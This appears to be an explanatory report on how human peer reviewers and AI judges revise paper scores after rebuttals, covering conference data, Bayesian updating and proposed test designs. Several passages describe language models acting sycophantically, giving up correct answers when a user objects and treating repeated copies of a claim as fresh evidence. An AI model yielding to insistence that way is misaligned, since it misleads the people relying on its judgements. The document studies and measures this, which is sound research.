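# How AI judges and human reviewers revise their assessments after a rebuttal

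## What happens in a rebuttal, and where AI judges now hear one

In peer review, researchers assess one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. At the large machine-learning conferences, which publish full papers and are often as prestigious as journals, reviewers write a report and give a score. The authors can then respond in a rebuttal before the reviewers settle their final scores. A reviewer may raise the score because the rebuttal contains a new result or a better argument, or merely because the author kept objecting, and the conference's records look the same in either case.

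The problem carries over to an AI judge, a language model asked to score or rule on another person's work. An AI judge of research papers is called an AI reviewer. Psychologists have studied how people revise first judgements since the 1970s. Research on how language models respond to a challenge is only a few years old, and most of it concerns factual questions or verdicts on other material, with far less on scores for papers. Anyone who wants an AI judge to consider rebuttals has to draw on both literatures, whose findings lead to different conclusions.

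### One paper, from first score to last

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) described its review cycle in its guide for 2025 reviewers. Reviewers had about three weeks to read their papers and write reviews. They listed each paper's strong and weak points, recommended acceptance or rejection with one or two key reasons, and asked the authors questions. ICLR released the reviews on 13 November 2024, and for the next two weeks reviewers, authors and area chairs (senior researchers who each oversee a batch of papers and recommend decisions) discussed them in writing. Area chairs and reviewers then spent two more weeks discussing borderline cases, and each reviewer gave a final recommendation.

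In an invented example, a paper proposes a way to find mislabelled pictures in training data. One reviewer likes the idea but notices that the paper doesn't compare it with the simplest existing method, which is to train a classifier and flag every picture where its confident prediction differs from the label. Without such a comparison method, called a baseline, nobody can tell whether the new method's extra complexity improves the results, so the reviewer gives a 5. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) explains that ICLR's scale in 2024 and 2025 allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Raising the score one step, to 6, would therefore move the paper from just below the line for acceptance to just above it.

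The author can reply in several ways. She can run the baseline and report that it catches 74% of the planted errors, while her method catches 81%. She can argue, without running it, that the baseline needs a set of pictures with checked labels, which her definition of the problem does not supply. Or she can write that the evaluation is already comprehensive, that the comparison is unnecessary, and that she hopes the reviewer will reconsider. The numbers are evidence, and the point about checked labels is an argument the reviewer can test against the paper. The third reply contradicts the review but gives the reviewer no new evidence or argument to assess. If the reviewer raises the score from 5 to 6, the record shows the same change whichever reply she gave.

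The replies she can make depend on the venue. ICLR lets reviewers ask for additional experiments of limited scope and lets authors revise the paper during the discussion. For its 2027 conference, it raises the page limit from nine to ten at that stage to make room for new results. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is more restrictive. In its answers to authors about rebuttals, AAAI (2025) allowed one reply of 2,500 characters to all the reviews together. It told authors not to provide new results, even if a reviewer had asked for them, because it said reviewers cannot properly validate rushed experiments. Authors could still explain why an experiment was unnecessary. At AAAI, then, our author could argue about the checked labels but could not post the 74 and the 81. A reviewer who holds at 5 there has had less evidence to consider than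 one who holds at 5 at ICLR, so the matching scores don't show that the two are equally stubborn.

Conferences tell reviewers to be willing to revise their assessments. ICLR asked them to stay open to changing the rating in either direction, and to state at the end what did or did not change their minds. The 2026 instructions for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) both tie revision to new information. In one of ICLR's two example reviews, the reviewer says in advance that they would be willing to raise the score given certain clarifications of the theory and experiments. Stating beforehand what would change the score is useful because it lets others check whether the rebuttal supplied it.

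Reviewers can also come under pressure from outside the formal discussion. Midway through the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. According to ICLR's retrospective (2026), reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The flaw had existed since the start of the rebuttal phase, and the organisers could no longer tell which score changes authors had earned and which resulted from pressure. They therefore reset every score to its value before the rebuttal, froze the discussion and asked newly assigned area chairs to work out where each paper would have ended up.

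### Anchoring, advocacy and sycophancy

Harassment is rare. Two more ordinary tendencies could distort a human reviewer's response to a rebuttal.

Anchoring means adjusting too little from a first estimate when new information arrives. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. In peer review, an anchored reviewer might give a paper a 5 and raise it only to a 6 when the rebuttal adds a missing baseline, even though they would have given it an 8 had the baseline been there from the start.

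Anchoring experiments are only loosely comparable to peer review. A number from a wheel carries no information, whereas a reviewer's 5 rests on hours of reading and deserves some weight. An unchanged score also doesn't prove anchoring. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports that at least three-quarters of ICLR scores in 2024 and 2025 did not change after the rebuttal, but many of those authors may have had no good answer to their reviews. The coarse scale also hides small changes of opinion, because a half-persuaded reviewer who gave a 6 cannot raise it to a 7 when the scale has no 7.

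The other tendency is the advocacy effect, the change in an evaluation caused by someone arguing for the work, beyond what the supplied facts justify. Suppose two reviewers see the same two numbers, 74 and 81, and one also reads a paragraph from the author on how decisive they are. If that reviewer gives a higher score, and the paragraph contained no further reason to, the difference is due to advocacy. "Advocacy effect" is a convenient label here for several separate findings about persuasion, including that inattentive listeners respond to the sheer number of arguments and that people tend to believe confident speakers. It is not a single established effect with a known size, and most of that research did not study reviewers of scientific papers.

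For language models, the corresponding worry is sycophancy, which means giving a user's view more weight than its support warrants. The usual explanation is how the models are trained. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. People often prefer answers that agree with them, even about things they have got wrong, so a model trained on enough of these choices will tend to agree when a user objects.

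The two literatures suggest that human reviewers and AI judges make opposite errors. An anchored human keeps a score of 5 after seeing good numbers, while a sycophantic model abandons it after reading a claim that the evaluation is already comprehensive. These errors would need opposite remedies. An instruction to be open-minded might help the human but make the model worse, and an instruction to stand firm could turn a pliable model into an anchored one.

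This contrast is an untested guess, and there are already reasons to think it is too neat. The advocacy effect, if reviewers are subject to it, pushes humans in the same direction as sycophancy pushes models. A model that is shown its own earlier review may stick to it, as a person would. The apparent source of the rebuttal may also matter, because sycophancy is directed at the user, and in many set-ups the user would be the conference and the rebuttal a document from a third party. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) even assumes that rebuttals have little effect on AI reviewers. It simulates AI reviewers that read one another's reports and revise their own, but it leaves out author replies, citing Jin and colleagues (2024) for the view that they play a limited role in such simulations.

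### Where AI judges stand in 2026

The largest deployment so far is the pilot at AAAI-26, a conference held in January 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human ones. The system used a frontier OpenAI model, with a code interpreter and web search, to assess each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. The model then criticised and revised its own draft review. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

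The AI reviewer gave no score or recommendation, and it did not reply to authors. Authors could rebut its review as they would a human one, but AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* states that the review would not change in response, though the human reviewers would read the reply and take it into account. If the AI reviewer had raised the missing baseline, our author's answer would have gone to the rest of the committee but not to the AI reviewer. Answering was optional, and any answer counted toward the 2,500 characters she had for replying to the human reviewers.

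That cautious arrangement left others to correct the AI reviewer's mistakes. Respondents to Biswas and colleagues' survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the widest margin for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own and more likely to overemphasize minor issues, both faults that a rebuttal is meant to correct. Among committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The respondents were volunteers, and for papers that reached the second phase, the questionnaire went out at the start of the rebuttal period, so it was not designed to measure how authors' replies affected anyone's opinion.

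ICML 2026 tested whether letting human reviewers use a language model makes a difference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared a conservative policy that banned such use with a permissive one that let reviewers use a model to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the papers. From the papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth, 1,686 papers, to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. Mean scores on a six-point scale were 3.31 under the conservative policy and 3.32 under the permissive one, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. A second randomization, of reviewers, allowed a comparison within 940 papers that had reviews under both policies, and the difference in scores was again close to zero. Reviews under the permissive policy were somewhat longer.

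The trial has no AI judge, and its primary outcomes do not include the change in a reviewer's score after the rebuttal, so its survey of participants is more relevant here. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted to using a model anyway. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy expressly forbade, and the forbidden uses included asking a model to assess a paper's quality or write the full review. Some "human" reviews in 2026 are therefore partly the work of a model. Data from before these tools became common is probably better for studying how people revise their scores unaided.

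NeurIPS followed with its own experiment. It planned to randomly assign consenting reviewers, paper by paper, to work alone, to consult a language model freely inside OpenReview, or to consult it with more structured guidance. Area chairs would assess the reviews without knowing how each was produced, and the organisers would log every exchange with the model. Those logs could be valuable if any include a reviewer asking the model for help assessing a rebuttal. No results appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

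In an earlier trial, at ICLR 2025, an AI system sent human reviewers private suggestions for improving their reviews. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* (2025) reports that both the authors' rebuttals and the reviewers' responses grew longer. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly, though the organisers had not designed the feedback to favour or disfavour papers.

Conferences are not letting AI decide on papers, even as the case for AI reviews gets stronger. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of 124 social-science and other scholarly drafts with reviews by well-paid human experts. An AI judge from a different developer preferred the AI reviews on every criterion, as did former journal editors. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better revisions, and a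 one-off comparison of reports cannot show how reviewers respond to a rebuttal.

Heng Li, a computational biologist, went through this literature in October 2026 and objected that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), Li concluded that no study had evaluated how AI reviews affect a standard review cycle in a realistic setting. Li defines a standard cycle as the usual one at journals, where authors must answer every comment point by point. AAAI-26 does not qualify because its authors could ignore the AI review. No such study seems to have appeared in the five weeks since.

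Li is concerned with the burden on authors. The gap is at least as wide on the judge's side, because none of the conference trials described here gave an AI reviewer a rebuttal and asked it to reconsider its score. Data for such a trial exists. *AI for Auto-Research* lists one dataset, Re², with 70,668 reviews and 53,818 rebuttals from 24 conferences. For now, AI judges receive rebuttals mainly in experiments, including some in which researchers give an AI reviewer a confident reply with no evidence and check whether its score changes.

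## Deciding what counts as a justified revision

Suppose one of these experiments finds that an AI reviewer raised its score on 30% of papers after the rebuttal. That figure doesn't show whether the reviewer judges well, because it combines increases justified by the rebuttal with increases authors got by insisting. Aiming for a lower or higher share doesn't help either, since a reviewer could lower it by ignoring decisive new experiments or raise it by rewarding every author who objects.

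Research on how language models handle objections runs into the same difficulty. It usually measures the flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after a user disagrees. Huang and Zhang note in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) that this rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) replace it with two requirements. "Pressure independence" requires the answer to stay the same when a claim of authority is added but the evidence is unchanged. "Evidence responsiveness" requires the answer to change when evidence for the opposite view replaces the original evidence. A judge that ignores all new input meets the first requirement perfectly but fails the second. Neither requirement specifies how much a particular message should change a judge's assessment.

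### How far a message should move a judge

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, supplies an answer. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving the message if a claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. In the invented paper on mislabelled pictures, the claim is that the new method beats the simple baseline. The reviewer starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. Suppose an author with a better method can report a gap like 81% against 74% in eight cases out of ten, while an author whose method is no better gets such a gap in one case out of ten, through luck or a carelessly tuned baseline. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so the odds become 8 to 1 and the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to 89%.

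The author could instead write that the evaluation is already comprehensive, but authors with weak papers write that too. If 95% of authors with a better method would send this reply, and 90% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and the probability that the method is better rises from 50% to just over 51%. Sending the reply again adds even less, because an author who has insisted once will probably insist again whether or not her method works. If 98% of authors with a better method would repeat the reply, and 97% of the others, the second message adds about a quarter of a percentage point. Persistence would be informative if authors with weak papers gave up sooner, but they have little reason to, since another message takes almost no effort.

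*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on one wire report would give him slightly more evidence, though less than two independent ones. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence reports with a shared source provide in an artificial setting where each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports that share a source are worth 1.70 independent reports if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and 1.27 if it is 0.6. If they merely relay the source, they are worth exactly one.

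Shao and colleagues described this mechanism to several language models and compared the weight each gave the reports with the exact weight. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched it almost perfectly at both intermediate levels. Claude Haiku 5.5, a lighter model running without extended reasoning, treated three relayed reports as about 2.9 independent ones. Those models had been told how the reports depended on one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested AI judges on false claims about invented people. Each claim was backed by one report or by several copies of it, and the judges could answer "unsure". The model phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies, while Gemini Pro went from 11% to 59%. Both experiments show that some models count repetition as evidence, but neither involved reviewing papers, so they don't show that an AI reviewer would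 raise a paper's score because of repetition.

Bayes' rule also explains why the same message may reverse one verdict and leave another standing. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a judge's probability from 45% to 62%, which reverses the verdict, but raises a more settled judge's only from 10% to 18%. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how settled seven models were by asking each question up to 100 times, then suggested a new, wrong answer. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched to that answer in 7% of the cases where its earlier answers had all agreed and in 77% of those where they had varied. An evaluator should therefore draw the AI judge's first score several times and compare rebuttals on papers where the score was about equally stable. A 5 that comes out as a 6 on every third run is easy to change. Even so, a message with a likelihood ratio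 near 1 justifies almost no change, however unsettled the judge was.

### Good reasons and good outcomes

Suppose the reviewer sees the 74 and the 81 and raises the score to a 6. A year later someone finds a bug in the baseline code, and the gap disappears. The 6 was a mistake, but the revision was warranted because the information available at the time supported it. If the reviewer had raised the score because the author kept objecting, the revision would have been unwarranted even if the method later proved excellent.

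The available information includes the paper itself. An evidence-free rebuttal might prompt a judge to reread an appendix and find the comparison it had thought was missing. Raising the score would then be justified, although the author had supplied nothing new. Huang and Zhang saw something similar on arithmetic problems with known answers. When a user voiced the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated in writing, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and it changed its answer in 98% of the replies to that opinion that showed no calculation. So it is worth asking a judge why it revised its assessment and checking that reason against the paper, although a written reason does not prove what caused the change.

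Most AI studies judge revisions at least partly by whether the final answer is correct, because their questions have answer keys. For instance, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) counts yielding only among answers that were right at first and updating only among those that were wrong. Separate rates are necessary because the overall effect on accuracy depends heavily on how often the judge was right at first.

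An AI judge that gives one of two verdicts, sound or unsound, might abandon 20% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones when challenged.

| Right verdicts before the challenge, out of 100 | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 8 | 72 |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

In the first batch, the challenge lowers the judge's accuracy by eight points, and an evaluator would call the judge sycophantic. In the second, the challenge raises accuracy by ten points, and the same evaluator might praise the judge's open mind. The judge behaves identically in both batches. It even changes more verdicts in the second batch, 30 against 24, but the share of changes that are corrupting, meaning away from the right answer, drops from two-thirds to one-third.

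*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for accuracy after a challenge. It equals the share of verdicts that were right times the fraction of those the judge keeps, plus the share that were wrong times the fraction of those it corrects. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) derives a break-even point from this rule. If the judge abandons right answers at rate k and corrects wrong ones at rate c, a challenge raises accuracy only when starting accuracy is below c/(c + k). For the judge in the table, that threshold is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

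A model's accuracy can fall after a second look even if it rarely abandons a right answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked models the same school mathematics questions twice. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo abandoned only 3.2% of its right answers, against 8.3% for Llama. Its accuracy fell because it had few wrong answers to correct. If it had started at 71% and had abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates as before, it would have risen to about 76%. A conference that moved to a more accurate AI judge could therefore find that rebuttals had begun to make assessments worse, even though the new judge abandoned a smaller share of its correct assessments than the old one.

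If the two rates stay constant over repeated rounds, accuracy converges on the break-even point wherever it starts, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. The first batch would go from 80 to 72 to 68.8 and the second from 50 to 60 to 64, both approaching 66.7. Their formula closely fitted five rounds of self-correction across several models and datasets, but each round showed the model only its latest answer. When an author keeps objecting, messages accumulate in the conversation, and the rates may not stay constant.

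### Measuring departures from Bayes without an answer key

None of this arithmetic works unless someone knows which verdicts were right, and a research paper has no agreed correct score. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get round the problem by checking whether a model's probabilities fit together. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they ask the model four things: how likely X is, how likely E would be if X were true, how likely E would be if X were false, and how likely X is given E. Bayes' rule turns the first three answers into a benchmark for the fourth:

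benchmark = P(E if X) × P(X) / [P(E if X) × P(X) + P(E if not X) × (1 − P(X))]

The model's Bayesian error is the distance between its fourth answer and this benchmark. Atwell and colleagues take the root mean square of this error over many questions. They ask for the fourth answer in three versions of the prompt. The first mentions nobody's opinion, the second adds that a named person believes X, and in the third the user says "I believe X." Comparing the last two separates deference to the user from the weight the model gives anyone's opinion.

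They tested this on small open models as well as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with questions about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third party moved Llama 3.2 3B by 0.62 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 65%. The same change added only 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, but the third party's opinion had already moved it by 0.32. Presenting a rebuttal as a third party's document might therefore reduce its influence on Llama 3.2 3B but make little difference to GPT-4o mini.

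*BASIL* found that when a model responds too little to evidence, social pressure can accidentally push it towards the rational belief. Suppose a model thinks a deal is 50% likely, then learns something it considers 80% likely if the deal is coming and 20% likely if it isn't. Those estimates imply a benchmark of 80%, but the model says 65%. The user then says they believe the deal will happen, without giving a reason, and the model moves to 78%. Its error has fallen from 15 points to 2. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern across their models and call the improvement a "compensatory distortion". When GPT-4o mini had fallen short of its benchmark and then moved towards the user's opinion, its error fell by 0.10. When it had already overshot, its error rose by about the same amount.

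Part of this result is arithmetic, because the analysis covers cases where the model moved towards the user's opinion, and an estimate that is already too high must get worse if it rises. The improvement in the stubborn cases is a real finding, since the models could have overshot the benchmark and ended up further from it. An AI judge's revision can therefore land nearer the right score and still be unwarranted. Training the judge to resist pressure may also expose a stubbornness that the pressure had been hiding.

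*BASIL* has a serious weakness as a standard for AI judges. It tests a model against its own likelihoods, so a judge with absurd standards of evidence would get a perfect result if it applied them consistently. The models were also far from consistent before any opinion was introduced. When Atwell and colleagues asked directly for probabilities, this initial error ranged from about 0.20 to 0.45, while adding the user's opinion changed a model's overall error by at most 0.06.

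*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared a model's confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. The model gave opposing advice too much weight when its first answer was hidden, but favoured that answer too strongly when it was visible. An AI reviewer that can reread its own review may therefore behave quite differently from one that sees only the score and the rebuttal, so a test should use the same setup as the conference.

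### A test that separates content from insistence

A more practical approach is to send the same AI judge different rebuttals to the same papers and compare the results. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct score, only which rebuttal offers more support. The design crosses three levels of content with two levels of insistence. For the paper on mislabelled pictures it might look like this:

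| Content | Sent once | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The evaluation is already comprehensive" | The same sentence in three successive turns |
| Weak | The 81% and 74%, from one run on a small sample | The same result in three successive turns |
| Strong | The 81% and 74%, from five runs on the full test set | The same result in three successive turns |

In a seventh arm, the judge receives no rebuttal and is only asked for its score again. It should be asked three times so that the results can be compared with those from the repeated messages.

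These arms give three measurements. The noise floor is how often the score changes when the judge is asked to score again. The extra movement for stronger content is the average change after the strong rebuttal minus the average change after the weak or empty one, with the number of messages held fixed. The extra movement for repetition is the average change after three messages minus the average change after one, with the content held fixed. A good AI judge shows clear extra movement for stronger content and almost none for repetition, and it responds to an empty rebuttal much as it does to a plain request to score again.

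Suppose asking again raises 8% of scores, an empty rebuttal raises 20% and a strong rebuttal raises 30%. The objection itself then accounts for 12 percentage points, and the evidence in the strong rebuttal adds only 10 more. An evaluator who tested only the strong rebuttal would have reported that the judge responds to evidence, without learning how much of the effect came from asking again or from the objection itself.

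The seventh arm is easy to leave out, but Huang and Zhang's results show why it matters. They replayed each conversation with the user's objection deleted and everything else unchanged. On the longest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers. Without that control, they would have counted all of those changes as sycophancy.

Any other difference between the arms can also distort the comparison. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found such a flaw in SycEval, a widely cited sycophancy test. SycEval had reported that models give way more often when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. But at the two weakest levels of objection, only the early version named a specific alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late version that also named one. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to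 50 percentage points more often, and when both versions named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five set-ups they tested.

Strong rebuttals also tend to be longer, more polite and more specific than empty ones, and are more likely to ask for a particular score. The evaluator should therefore pad the empty rebuttal to the same length, keep the tone constant, and have either every version or no version ask for a 6. The judge also needs a reply limit that leaves room for reasoning. In Lee's experiment, when the small model Qwen3-4B could reply with at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words), a bare "are you sure?" lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, a drop within the margin of error. With 1,024 tokens, the same challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Lee tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, but a reply limit is easy to raise.

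Mohsin and colleagues used a crossed design of this kind to build training data, combining three strengths of authority claim with two opposing sets of evidence. They found that the most revealing combination was pressure towards one answer with evidence for the other. A rebuttal test could use this combination by adding an author who insists on a higher score but reports that the baseline caught 83% of the errors and her method only 81%. A judge that follows the evidence should keep the score the same or lower it.

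### How many papers the test needs

Differences between arms are easy to mistake for chance when the test is small. To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, using separate papers for each arm, the usual approximation is:

papers per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a one-in-twenty risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. If scores rise for 30% of papers in one arm and 20% in another, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 papers per arm. Seven arms would need about 2,030 papers. Halving the gap, to 25% against 20%, raises the number to about 1,090 papers per arm.

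An AI judge can score the same paper in every arm, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the others, so the experiment needs fewer papers. A human reviewer cannot forget the strong rebuttal before reading the empty one. How many fewer papers are needed depends on how often the arms disagree. If the strong rebuttal alone raises the score on 15% of papers and the empty one alone on 5%, the gap is still ten points, but about 155 papers are enough to detect it. Testing whether repetition works better without content behind it takes more papers, because it compares two differences. With separate papers in each arm, that test needs roughly twice as many per arm to detect a gap of the same size.

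Evaluators need to take particular care when measuring extra movement for repetition, because they hope to find none. A test on 50 papers may find no significant effect only because it was too small to detect one. Gupta and colleagues report that there is no effect only when an equivalence test or a similar check supports that conclusion. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a set limit, which the evaluator should choose before seeing any results. For an AI judge, that limit might be a rise of two percentage points in the share of scores that go up.

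## Establishing how far human reviewers move after a rebuttal

Human reviewers are the obvious comparison for an AI judge that receives rebuttals. The best data on how reviewers revise their scores come from ICLR, but OpenReview displays only the latest version of each score, so a change from 5 to 6 appears only as a 6. Kargaran and colleagues therefore saved the scores when ICLR released its reviews in 2024 and 2025, and compared them with the final ones.

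### Score changes at ICLR

In 2024, reviewers left 81% of 26,878 scores unchanged, raised 17% and lowered about 1%. In 2025, they left 75% of 46,353 scores unchanged, raised 23% and lowered about 1%. The mean score rose from 4.86 to 5.14 in 2024 and from 4.78 to 5.15 in 2025.

These small average rises come from a minority of reviewers who raised their scores substantially. Their average increase was about 1.7 points in both years, from roughly 4.6 to 6.3. The scale partly explains the size of these increases, since a reviewer who gave a 3 or a 6 could not go up by less than two points. In 2025, only 3% of reviewers who kept their overall score changed their rating of the paper's soundness, contribution or presentation, or of their own confidence.

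The most common increases were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5, so most of the movement was near the acceptance threshold. In 2025, 23% of individual scores rose, but the average rose for 51% of papers, because a typical paper has four reviewers and one reviewer raising their score is enough to raise the average. An AI reviewer that scores each paper once should therefore be compared with the 23%. ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average rose and 8% of those whose average stayed the same. It accepts about 30% of papers overall, and nearly a fifth of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards.

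All these figures include reviews that the authors never answered. In 2025, authors replied to 73% of reviews. Kargaran and colleagues' counts imply that reviewers raised about 30% of scores when authors replied and about 4% when they didn't. For 2024, the counts imply 22% and 0.2%. The low figures aren't a reliable measure of how often human reviewers raise scores without a rebuttal, because many authors who don't reply have probably given up on a weak paper.

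The series ends with 2025. ICLR reset its 2026 scores after reviewers' names leaked, and it had also replaced the old scale with one from 0 to 10 in steps of two.

Reviewers of the same paper also ended up closer together. In 2024, the average gap between two reviewers' scores shrank from 1.46 points to 1.31, and in 2025 from 1.46 to 1.33. The gap fell by 41% and 48% for papers that ICLR chose for talks, but by only 6% or 7% for rejected papers.

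This convergence doesn't prove that reviewers copied one another. Suppose a paper has scores of 8, 8, 8 and 5, and the author resolves the fourth reviewer's only objection. That reviewer could then move to an 8 without looking at the other scores. The large drop for talks also partly reflects selection, since a paper is more likely to earn a talk if its one critical reviewer raises their score. The timing of the changes is more suggestive of copying. Kargaran and colleagues found that many changes, mostly rises, came within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have written a reply. But they had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see the other scores.

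Even so, a pull towards the average is unlikely to explain the overall rise in scores. It would lower scores about as often as it raised them, unless low scorers changed their scores far more readily than high scorers. At ICLR, rises outnumbered falls by 13 to 1 in 2024 and 17 to 1 in 2025. New results, better explanations and the authors' advocacy could each have raised scores, and the counts can't separate their effects.

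### Why longer discussions accompany higher scores

Discussions were longer when scores rose. In 2025, authors and reviewers exchanged an average of 2.21 turns when the score rose, compared with 1.47 when it stayed the same. The reviewer posted at least once in 87% of the cases where the score rose and 39% of those where it stayed the same.

But the extra turn may be a result of the higher score. A reviewer who has changed their mind usually writes to say so, as ICLR asks them to, while an unmoved reviewer can stay silent. The type of complaint could also lead to both more discussion and a higher score. In the invented paper on mislabelled pictures, the reviewer complains about a missing baseline. The author can run it and discuss the results with the reviewer, who then has a reason to raise the score. She could do much less to answer a reviewer who found the whole idea unoriginal. Lowered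 scores came with 2.04 turns on average, which is also more than unchanged scores did, so discussion seems to be partly a sign that the reviewer is paying attention.

The relationship between author responses and acceptance even reverses for strong papers. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied 20,666 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with an average score below 5, those with more author responses had higher acceptance rates. The gain was modest for scores between 5 and 6, and papers scoring above 6 had lower acceptance rates when they had more responses. Jung and colleagues suggest that prolonged debate may undermine a strong paper. It seems at least as likely that authors write many replies about a strong paper only when a reviewer has found a serious problem.

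The ICLR 2025 trial of private AI suggestions to reviewers comes closer to testing cause and effect, because the system covered a random half of the reviews and lengthened both reviewers' and authors' replies. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report that reviewers edited their scores after the rebuttal for 31.7% of the reviews in that half, against 30.6% in the control group. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions also rewrote their initial reviews. Still, if longer discussion by itself caused large rises in scores, the difference would probably have been bigger.

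### How much the first review already predicts

Some reviewers seem ready to raise their scores before they read the rebuttal. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, examined 73,000 pairs of scores from before and after the rebuttal at ICLR 2024 and 2025. They removed the score from each initial review and had a language model, Gemini Flash 3.0, guess it from the text. Scores later rose in 31.9% of cases where the text read as more positive than the reviewer's actual score, compared with 8.3% where it read as more negative.

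The review of the mislabelled-pictures paper could belong to the second group. The reviewer likes the idea, has one complaint and gives a 5, but a model given only the text might predict a 6. Perhaps the reviewer was holding back a point until the author answered. The starting scores may also explain part of the difference. A model's predictions tend to be less extreme than the actual scores, so the text will often seem too positive for a very low score, and very low scores also have the most room to rise.

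Data from another conference partly support the same conclusion. In *From peer review nuances to best practices*, Lu (2026) studied 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that keeps reviewers' scores from before and after the rebuttal. Four language models predicted scores from the review text. Three came closer to the score after the rebuttal than to the one the reviewer had originally given with that text. The fourth, which was the best at predicting the original score, came closer to the original. Lu also warns that many datasets don't specify which version of the score they contain. Comparing an AI judge's revisions with human ones requires a dataset with both.

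Louis and colleagues then tested how well they could predict which scores would rise, using 6,705 cases where author and reviewer had engaged with each other. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that, given one randomly chosen score that rose and one that didn't, the predictor rates the first as more likely to rise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Features of the initial review alone gave an AUC of 0.747, and a minimal set of them gave 0.696. Adding features of the exchange between author and reviewer raised the AUC to 0.804.

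Someone who has read only the first review can order about three in four pairs correctly, and someone who has also read the discussion can order about four in five. The discussion adds information, but much less than the first review does. Some of that added information may come from the reviewer's own comments, since a remark such as "this resolves my concern" makes the new score easy to predict.

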